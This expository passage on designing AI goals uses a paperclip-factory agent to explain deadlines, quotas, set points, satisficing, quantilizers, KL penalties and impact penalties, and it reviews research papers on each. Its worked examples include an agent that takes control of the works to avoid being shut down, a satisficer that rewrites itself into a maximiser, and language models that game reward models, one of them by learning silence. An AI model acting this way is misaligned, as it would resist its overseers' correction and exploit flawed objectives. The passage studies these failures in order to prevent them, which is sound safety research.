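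The goal "deliver the milk within ten minutes" removes most of this incentive. After ten minutes, Sia can no longer turn a failure into a success, so it gains nothing by checking. The same applies if the owner of the works asks for a million paperclips by noon on Friday.

The goal needs both a deadline and a limit on quantity. If the owner asks for as many paperclips as possible by noon on Friday, the agent will use all the wire it can get until then. If she asks for a million paperclips with no deadline, the agent may keep checking them forever.

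The agent can still do a lot of damage before the deadline. Suppose the job takes three days and the owner allows five. The agent can use the other two days for recounts, extra paperclips and spare machinery. It might also drain the river if this made the machines slightly less likely to overheat. Only the number of paperclips at noon on Friday affects its score, so it has no reason to let the river recover afterwards or to avoid a plan that wrecks the factory on Saturday.

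How much a deadline limits the agent also depends on how fast the agent works. A human manager couldn't buy up the district's wire in ten minutes, but a program might do so in a few seconds. However, *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile than working directly on the task. A deadline is therefore better at preventing projects that take years to become useful than at preventing quick, harmful ones.

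The agent can't be certain of the time, just as it can't be certain of its paperclip count. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and the deadline hasn't passed, a recount that was worth 0.0009 before the deadline is worth 0.0000000009 after it. This is still more than zero, so an agent with free resources would make the recount. Even if the agent were certain that the deadline had passed, it would have no reason to prefer stopping, because all its options would score the same. The owner would need to add a small penalty for acting, or arrange for the agent to shut down.

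### Yearly quotas

A repeated target gives the agent a reason to protect its ability to meet future quotas. Suppose the owner asks for 10 million paperclips every year, and the agent scores 1 for each year it succeeds. There is a 5% chance each year that the owner will close the factory permanently. If the agent does nothing to prevent this, it can expect to meet about 12.2 of the next 20 quotas.

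Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has met this year's quota and could take over the local power grid to check more thoroughly. The check can't be worth more than 0.001. If taking over the grid has even a 1% chance of provoking people into shutting the agent down for good, the expected loss in future quotas is about 0.12, so the agent leaves the grid alone. In this respect, a yearly quota may be safer than a single order with no deadline.

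But the quota also gives the agent a reason to stop the owner from closing the works. Suppose it could try to take control of the works from her, and would meet all twenty quotas if it succeeded and none if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 61%, because 0.61 × 20 = 12.2. An agent with a single order due on Friday has no such interest in what happens to the works the following year. The quota therefore stops restraining the agent, and gives it a reason to act against people, when they probably can't stop it.

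### Do theorems about power-seeking show that agents are dangerous?

The agents in these examples care about very little besides paperclips. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results about such agents don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. The work he criticises includes the regional model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and that an agent could pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such concerns or override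 them on an enormous scale.

Thorstad doesn't think the theorems do this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent will take resources from a region if it gains enough elsewhere, but Thorstad points out that most people sometimes do the same, and sometimes should. The theorem doesn't show that the agent would take enough to cause a catastrophe. The designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, and Thorstad expects them to make it large. He also objects to a model in which the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but has preferences too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. Theorems by Turner and colleagues concern agents that keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Thorstad thinks this behaviour falls well short of seeking power over humanity.

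He suggests several possible fixes, such as capping the agent's utility, making the agent averse to risk, or giving it moral constraints. The agent could also estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose the agent at the works is again trying to make as many paperclips as possible, and estimates γ at 0.99 for buying the district's wire and 0.9 for also draining the river. Multiplying by γ gives 13.07 million for the wire plan and 13.86 million for the river plan, so the agent still drains the river. Multiplying by γ² gives 12.94 million and 12.47 million, so it leaves the river alone but still takes the fence maker's wire. The method depends on the agent predicting people's judgements well, and Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many of them.

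Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to make one million paperclips shows that a limit on utility isn't enough by itself. The agent's utility can't exceed 1, but it still has a reason to use more resources if doing so sacrifices nothing else it values. The limit helps only if the agent also cares about something else, which can then outweigh the small possible gain from continuing.

Giving more weight to people's region also has a weakness, because the agent may rearrange the region to suit its objective, as in the Bit Universe. Thorstad could reply that sensible designers would notice this and write a better objective. That may not be easy, given Marklund and colleagues' later result about how much information a safe objective would need.

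Thorstad is right that we can't tell from these theorems how likely a catastrophe is. But the owner doesn't need to know what most AI systems would do to work out whether her instructions give her agent a reason to keep taking resources.

### Set points

A target can also be a level that the agent has to maintain, where too much is as bad as too little. A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, and a healthy body does the same for its temperature and blood sugar. Biologists call this homeostasis, and the level is called a set point.

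The owner could ask the agent to keep 100,000 paperclips in the warehouse. If s is the current stock, one suitable score is −(s − 100,000)². Having 10,000 too many lowers the score as much as having 10,000 too few, so the agent has no reason to exceed the target. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out that in living things an excess harms the objective the organism was pursuing, as when an animal that must eat to stay healthy damages its health by overeating.

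A set point doesn't remove every incentive to control the surroundings. Customers' orders vary, which moves the stock away from 100,000, so the agent could keep the stock steadier by forcing customers to order the same amount every day. The owner can weaken this incentive by allowing a tolerance range, for example by giving the same score to any stock between 95,000 and 105,000, so that small changes in demand don't affect the score.

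If the agent has several set points, its choices also depend on how it combines the deviations from them. Suppose it can either let two levels each be 10 units off target, or keep one exactly on target and let the other be 20 units off. If it adds the deviations, both choices give a total of 20, and it has no reason to prefer the balanced one. If it adds the squares, the balanced choice gives 100 + 100 = 200 and the unbalanced one gives 400, so it chooses the balanced one.

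### How language models handled set points

A language model that is given a goal may not pursue exactly that goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple tasks. The models did ten trials of 100 steps each. At each step, the model received the current quantities as text and replied with an amount to harvest or consume. It then received a reward, and the earlier steps stayed in the conversation so that it could learn from them.

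In one task the model had to keep a single level near its target while random changes pushed it up or down. Another task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The model could raise either level by consuming more, but if a level was too high it could only wait for random changes to bring it down. A third task had no upper target. The model could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, and the reward for each further unit fell as that total grew, so keeping the totals balanced earned the most reward. In the last task the model had to harvest potatoes steadily from a stock that grew back more slowly when less of it remained.

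Both models largely succeeded with one set point. With two, both sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target, often after handling the task well for many steps. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published step-by-step records of selected failures, including these:

| Task and model | Start of the runaway behaviour | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two set points, GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One level 227 above its target of 100 |
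| Two set points, GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One level 131 above its target |
| Two set points, GPT-4o mini | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | One level 10,978 above its target |
| Two totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two totals with a hint to balance them, GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

In the accelerating trial, the model consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. With a few interruptions, it kept increasing the amount by five until it reached 325 at step 99. The other level stayed close to its target throughout.

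The hint that balancing the two totals was beneficial improved the models' performance. In one trial with the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with totals of 659 and 571. In the potato task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much for the stock to recover well. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 but then harvested too little, and at the end of one trial it was still repeating the amounts 2, 3 and 4.

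Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation, but the models weren't maximising the reward they received. In the task with two set points, the reward fell as a level moved further from its target, so an agent maximising the reward would have stopped consuming. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a maximiser would do with a set point, and better evidence that a language model may fail to pursue one at all, even when it receives accurate feedback at every step.

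The cause is uncertain. The models may have continued the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. This explanation fits the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 particularly well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may favour "more is better" as a default, or may simply add different aims together, so that pursuing one and ignoring the rest is often good enough. They propose training models with rewards that diminish as each aim is met, so that balancing the aims scores best. In a later abstract, from 2026, *BioBlue* puts forward the repeated-pattern explanation but leaves open why the failures happen only when there are several objectives.

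It is also hard to say how common the failures are, because the paper doesn't give overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues say that the models succeeded to the end in some trials. They prefer to look at individual trials because averages hide the pattern when failures begin at different steps, or when the first level runs away in one trial and the second in another, so that the two cancel out. This is a good reason to publish the individual records, but a count of failed trials wouldn't have hidden failures in this way. Both models were small ones from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable systems, which may not fail in the same way.

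The models failed when the conversation was still far shorter than the maximum they could handle, so running out of room did not cause the failures. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar result from Vending-Bench, a test in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, with no clear connection to when its memory of the conversation filled up.

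A set point makes this kind of failure easy to detect from outside. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the level with 100 and block further consumption while the level was too high.

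## Decision rules that stop short of the maximum

Targets, deadlines and set points all change what counts as success. The factory's owner could instead keep the goal the same, so that more paperclips always score higher, and change the rule the agent uses to pick a plan.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon named such a rule "satisficing" in 1956, blending "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices sets an aspiration level, looks at her options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. If none does after a while, she adjusts the level and keeps looking. Simon wanted to explain how people decide when they lack the information or the computing power to find the best option.

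Suppose the agent's aspiration level is nine million expected paperclips. All three of its original plans reach it, with 10.0, 13.2 and 15.4 million. If the agent follows Simon's procedure and starts from what the works did last month, the first plan it finds is to use the usual wire, and it stops there. The river is safe only because of the search order, since an agent that considered cooling first would drain it.

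In AI safety, a satisficer is usually any agent that accepts every option above a threshold, regardless of how it searches. This definition determines which plans are acceptable but not which one the agent will carry out. An agent that has evaluated all three plans and is indifferent among them may drain the river or leave it alone.

A threshold on expected paperclips is also different from a cap on the score. A gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten billion paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected yield of ten million, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine million accepts it. An agent whose score stops rising at nine million values the same gamble at only 9,000 paperclips and rejects it. But the capped agent is still a maximiser and has the same incentive to keep recounting as an agent with a fixed target, while the satisficer can stop as soon as its expectation passes nine million.

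### Can a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficing may not last in an agent that can rewrite its own program. If E is the expected value and U the agent's utility, then in general

E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)

because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has some complicated strategy that reaches its threshold, "become a maximiser and let it work out the strategy" reaches the threshold too, and may be much easier to find. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless someone has programmed very good criteria for ruling this out.

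The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the agent. To predict that the agent will become one, we must also assume that it takes the easiest acceptable route. That assumption would no longer hold if the owner added a tie-breaking rule requiring the agent to choose, among the options that reach the threshold, the one that leaves its program unchanged.

A tie-breaking rule makes no difference when only one option is good enough, and a commenter on Armstrong's post constructed such a case. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows she won't be able to refuse the nine, since nine is enough for her, so her expectation is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. Rewriting herself as a maximiser is the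 only option that meets her threshold, because she would then hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

A loss from making the change can block this. If Sally loses the equivalent of 0.1 paperclips by rewriting herself, the rewrite brings in only 8.9, short of the nine she needs. The loss has to be larger than the margin by which the rewrite would otherwise exceed nine. With a final prize of twelve instead of ten, the rewrite is still worth 9.9 after the loss, and Sally goes ahead. In the version where her options are worth 8.5 and 8.9, neither reaches nine, so the designer has to specify what she does then. If the rule is to take the best available option, she rewrites herself. Simon's rule, to lower the aspiration level, would let her stay as she is.

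Sally could also avoid the rewrite by settling on a whole strategy ("refuse nine, take ten") before the show. But Armstrong points out that she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. He also tried requiring that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. An agent under that rule would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expectation can't drop without new information.

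The tie-breaking rule and the cost, like the owner's two-metre rule for the river, must also cover anything the agent builds or hires. Otherwise a satisficer could delegate the work to a separate maximiser, which may keep going after the satisficer would have stopped. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* takes a more radical approach and looks for agents that work towards an aspiration without having a utility function.

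### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does say which acceptable option the agent takes: it draws one at random. Her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that some source the designer trusts would choose each action. The source might be a human manager. For a chosen fraction q, the agent then does the following:

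1. It ranks the possible plans by expected utility.
2. It keeps the plans at the top of the ranking that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the manager. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser limited to plans the manager might conceivably choose.

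The safety guarantee follows from the third step. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of plan a. The plans the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so to make their probabilities add up to 1 it divides each by q. Every other plan gets zero. (If a plan straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever is left over, which is less than D(a)/q.) So for every plan, the agent's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

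Now let H(a) be the harm plan a does, in any unit, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by H(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which plans cause it.

Suppose one plan in 100,000 that a manager might choose would ruin the river for good, and suppose it also happens to make the most paperclips:

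| Rule | Chance of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| Imitate the manager (q = 1) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain |

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, replies to the worry that an agent might delegate to a maximiser. Building one is a good way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. If managers almost never set up a maximiser to run the works, the quantilizer does so at most 1/q times as often as they do.

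Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee from the same information. Suppose we know only that the average hidden harm under the trusted distribution is k, and a rule picks some plan a with probability higher than D(a)/q. All the harm might come from that plan, which would then do k/D(a) harm, so the rule's expected harm would be more than k/q. A rule that guarantees at most k/q must therefore give every plan a probability of at most D(a)/q. Quantilizing gets the most paperclips within this limit because it gives the highest-scoring plans their full allowed probability first.

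Adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the agent's score does not replace a quantilizer's protection, which depends on choosing actions at random. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, points out that an agent maximising such a mixed score still tends to settle on one action and take it every time. If the hidden harm is concentrated in that action, the loss has no limit.

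### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. An owner with records of 200 past plans can learn almost nothing from them about disasters with a probability of 1 in 100,000. She could train a model on the records and sample from it. For simplicity, *Quantilizers explained simply* recommends drawing N plans and carrying out the best as a rough substitute for quantilizing. This has a similar bound, because a plan must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing plan a at least once in N attempts is at most N × D(a). Training an agent to quantilize by itself is still an open problem, according to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

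A very accurate model of the manager causes a different difficulty. Suppose it predicts with 99.9% confidence that she will order the usual wire. All the better options together then have a probability of at most 0.1%, so even with q = 0.01 the agent orders the usual wire at least nine times in ten. At the other extreme, the designer might know nothing about managers and give every option the same probability. If most of the ways to make a lot of paperclips involve controlling more wire and electricity, then so do most of the plans in the top 1%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems about power-seeking beyond maximisers and covers quantilizers of this kind.

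Repeating the choice raises the risk. A 1-in-1,000 daily chance of disaster becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 days, compared with 1% for the manager. The expected number of disasters is still only 100 times hers, but that factor can grow if harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose managers buy all the district's wire on one day in 100, and the fence maker goes out of business only if this happens three days running. Under ordinary management, the chance of this in any given three days is one in a million. If buying all the wire scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it every day, and the fence maker's ruin becomes a million times as likely. The owner can restore the factor of 100 by having the agent quantilize once over complete three-day plans, which limits the risk to at most 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the agent can no longer pick from the top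 1% each morning.

Ordinary plans may already do harm, and the agent can multiply it by up to 1/q. If one ordinary plan in 100 pollutes the river, the bound for q = 0.01 is a probability of 1, which is no protection. Even modest harm makes a small q a bad choice. Suppose that ordinary plans do hidden harm the owner would give up 50,000 paperclips to avoid, and that the averages are as follows (in millions, and again invented):

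| q | Average paperclips | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.01 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The best of these is 0.1. To choose it, though, the owner needs an estimate of the harm she left out of the objective.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of all ordinary plans include upkeep of the riverbank worth two million paperclips to the owner, while the other half do two million of damage. The average hidden harm is zero, so the simple bound suggests no hidden loss. But if the damaging plans make more paperclips, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and does two million of damage every time. Carey's version of the guarantee accounts for this. If no plan has a hidden benefit above c, the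 hidden loss is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q, which here is exactly two million. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, he proves that imitating the manager is the only strategy with any guarantee. If instead hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Quantilizing also limits performance, because a quantilizer can't choose a plan that its trusted source would never produce. With q = 0.01, its typical plan is about as good as the best of a manager's 100 attempts. Carey thinks the method is useful only for tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough, and where the people giving the demonstrations don't make the mistakes that the objective fails to account for.

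### Two sets of experiments

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a quantilizing agent on a small grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, one tile that appeared to give 1 but really gave nothing, and empty tiles that gave 0.1. Two standard learning methods, run 100 times for a million steps each, couldn't overcome the false reward, but quantilizing helped. An idealised case shows why. An agent that divides its time equally among four goal tiles and the false one averages a true reward of 0.72, while an agent that stays on the false one gets nothing.

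Carey used harder tasks and human demonstrations. In each task, he gave the agent a flawed objective and measured its success by a different one. A car that had to get out of a valley earned reward for being further to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forwards, and a pinball player could accumulate points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximise the flawed objective exploited it in all three tasks, and every quantilizer did better than they did.

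Imitating all the demonstrations was much harder to beat. Only the hopping robot's quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did slightly worse. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball. However, it is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were small neural networks that imitated the top-scoring demonstrations, 380 games' worth in total for pinball. His results support limiting optimisation more than they support quantilizing.

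### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models have used a related limit on a large scale. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score well with a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like an answer. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. This penalty compares the behaviour of the two language models, unlike an impact penalty, the subject of the next section, which compares states of the world.

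The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the new model's probability of giving answer a and ρ(a) the reference model's, then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

which is the average of the log of the ratio between them, in units called nats. Training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, gives the known solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as updating a prior belief, the reference model, on the evidence in the reward. Without the penalty, they note, training collapses the model onto a few answers.

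Sampling can come very close to the same result without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. At equal reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the exact solution's.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. Another agent can stay within 4.6 nats and still be far more dangerous, because the quantilizer limits the ratio of its probability to the trusted probability for every plan, while KL divergence limits only the average of that ratio's logarithm. The table compares three agents, each allowed to move as far from the trusted distribution as this quantilizer does, but by a different measure. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1.

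| What the designer limits | Limit | Highest possible chance of the 1-in-100,000 disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for every single plan | 100 | 0.1% |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 3% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 46% |

According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues have proved that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. It also describes earlier measurements by Gao and colleagues, which showed that as training moves a model away from the reference, the true quality of its answers first improves and then declines, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

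Whether a KL penalty prevents the decline depends on how large the reward model's rare mistakes are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, the best policy under a weak enough penalty achieves arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. For example, if an error of size M has probability 1/M² and M is one million, a policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time gains 10,000 in average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.2 nats from the reference model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that later sources of reward may not be.

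### When the reference is itself an imitation

The reference model is only an imitation of the people the designer trusts, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can have a tiny KL divergence from the imitator and an infinite one from the people it imitates. A good imitator gives small probabilities to actions those people would never take, because it can't rule those actions out, and an agent seeking reward can then take them while staying close to the imitator.

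Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the managers have always left the river alone, and the district has never had a power cut. One model predicts that the managers will carry on as usual after a power cut. Another makes the same predictions about everything so far, so no record can rule it out in favour of the first, but it predicts that they will maximise paperclips from the first power cut onwards. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The agent can therefore wait for a power cut and then maximise paperclips for a one-off KL penalty of around 14 nats, however long it continues. More data helps only as the simple events that have never happened run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens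 extraordinarily slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty, with unmodified Mixtral as the reference.

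With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which silence was the obvious continuation and used almost none. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

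Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the theorem relies on behaviour that is simple because it earns a lot of reward, and silence was simple for other reasons.

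As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to take an action, so a limit on how far the agent may depart from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit applied to the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for it.

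### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Recent work on training has found the same trade-off as in the choice of Taylor's q. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty holds the agent to the level of a poor reference policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward again. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both problems in language models. Strong penalties stalled learning, and ordinary ones allowed the model to collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts. This happened because KL in this direction penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of good answers the model used to give, so a shortcut that the reference model already takes occasionally incurs little penalty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with automatic checkers, similarly concludes from theory that the penalty keeps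 cheating rare if cheating is rare in the reference model and the permitted divergence is small.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model during training. This loosens the limit, just as taking the top 10% of the top 10% amounts to taking the top 1%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that k rounds with strength β should end at the same policy as one round with strength β/k. In its experiments, the reward model's score was about as expected, but the true reward was significantly higher than after a single round. The theory of where training ends can't explain this difference, so the cause is probably the path training takes.

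Others have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts from 2025 that improved models' reasoning without it, one on the grounds that a large departure from the original model is fine if the reasoning gets better. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a faulty reward can do but leaves the fault in place, and recommends correcting the reward instead. An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but worsened them with one designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

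## Impact penalties and the world they compare against

An agent can behave much like a reference model and still have drastic effects. If the works normally orders its wire on the first of the month, an agent that does the same during a shortage may take the last wire in the district. An impact penalty applies to the effects themselves. The designer chooses a baseline, which is a state of the world to compare with the actual one, and a deviation measure, which turns the difference into a number. The agent then maximises

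task score − μ × deviation from the baseline

where μ is the penalty weight (some papers write λ or β). Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that most proposals fit this form, so researchers can study the three parts separately.

Suppose the owner of the works can measure impact in points (invented, like the plans). The last four columns give each plan's score, in millions, at different penalty weights:

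| Plan | Expected paperclips | Impact | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 2 | μ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual wire | 10.0 million | 1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| District's wire | 13.2 million | 5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 3.2 | −46.8 |
| District's wire and river cooling | 15.4 million | 20 | 13.4 | 5.4 | −24.6 | −224.6 |

The agent drains the river at a weight of 0.1, buys the district's wire at 0.5, uses the usual wire at 2, and does nothing at 12.

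A penalty is more flexible than a constraint, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would stop it from breaking eggs, however valuable the omelette was. With a suitable penalty, the agent breaks the eggs but walks around a vase in its path, because breaking the vase would save only a few seconds.

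### Why penalise every large effect

The owner could instead list the effects she objects to, such as draining the river. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that such a list has to grow with the agent's power. A weak agent asked to cure someone's cancer will look for compounds that attack the tumour. A powerful agent could also destroy the cancer by killing the patient, so the designer adds a rule against killing, then one against imprisoning people, then one against reducing their happiness or freedom. A penalty on all large changes covers effects that nobody has imagined.

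An impact penalty makes sense only if the world is already in a fairly good state. Lindner and colleagues cite Shah and others' observation that people have generally arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Penalising large changes is therefore a rough way to protect what people value without describing it.

### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task and R is the penalty for impact. They require u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to. Without that limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any penalty. At μ = 2, for example, a plan to make a trillion paperclips would score higher than the usual wire unless its impact exceeded about 500,000 points, 25,000 times the impact of draining the river.

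If u stops rising at 10 million paperclips, the three plans have expected task scores of 10.0, 9.6 and 9.0 million, so using the usual wire scores highest even before the penalty. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent never accepts an expected impact above 10/μ points. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to stop checking its work, which a fixed target alone does not. At μ = 2, an extra 0.1% chance of reaching the target justifies at most 0.005 points of impact, far less than the agent would cause by taking over a power grid to recount its paperclips.

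The baseline is the world as it would probably be if the agent had never started. To make such a world possible, the designers send the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The agent compares the probable future given X with the probable future given ¬X. This works however rare ¬X is, as long as it is possible, because a probability conditional on ¬X assumes that ¬X has happened.

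Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the agent in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. They use the box to stop people from reacting to the news that the agent is on, not to restrain the agent. The two futures then differ only because of what the agent decides.

The two futures will differ anyway, since even a tiny change moves particles and the differences grow over time. Suppose the agent serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election. Partly as a result, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, because any number of small events could have swung the election. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes, judged in advance, instead of actual histories.

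Their most concrete measure describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these variables, then

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

They hope that an agent couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables, and that each added variable makes a loophole harder to find. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent only estimates them. But the designers must leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the agent is on, such as its own electricity use.

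Taking the maximum causes a problem when there are many variables. Suppose there are 1,000 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes" if the agent is off, and the agent raises every chance to 90%. Any complete set of 1,000 answers still has a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵, so R is practically zero even though the agent has changed the chances for every variable. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a gap of 0.4. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work, and a designer working with billions of variables would need one.

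Another of their measures is how much it matters to know that the agent ran. They take a large set of utility functions, ideally covering everything people might care about, and check how much each one's expected value changes between X and ¬X. If the works agent has a low impact, learning that it was on should hardly change anyone's expectations about the river, local wages or the price of fences.

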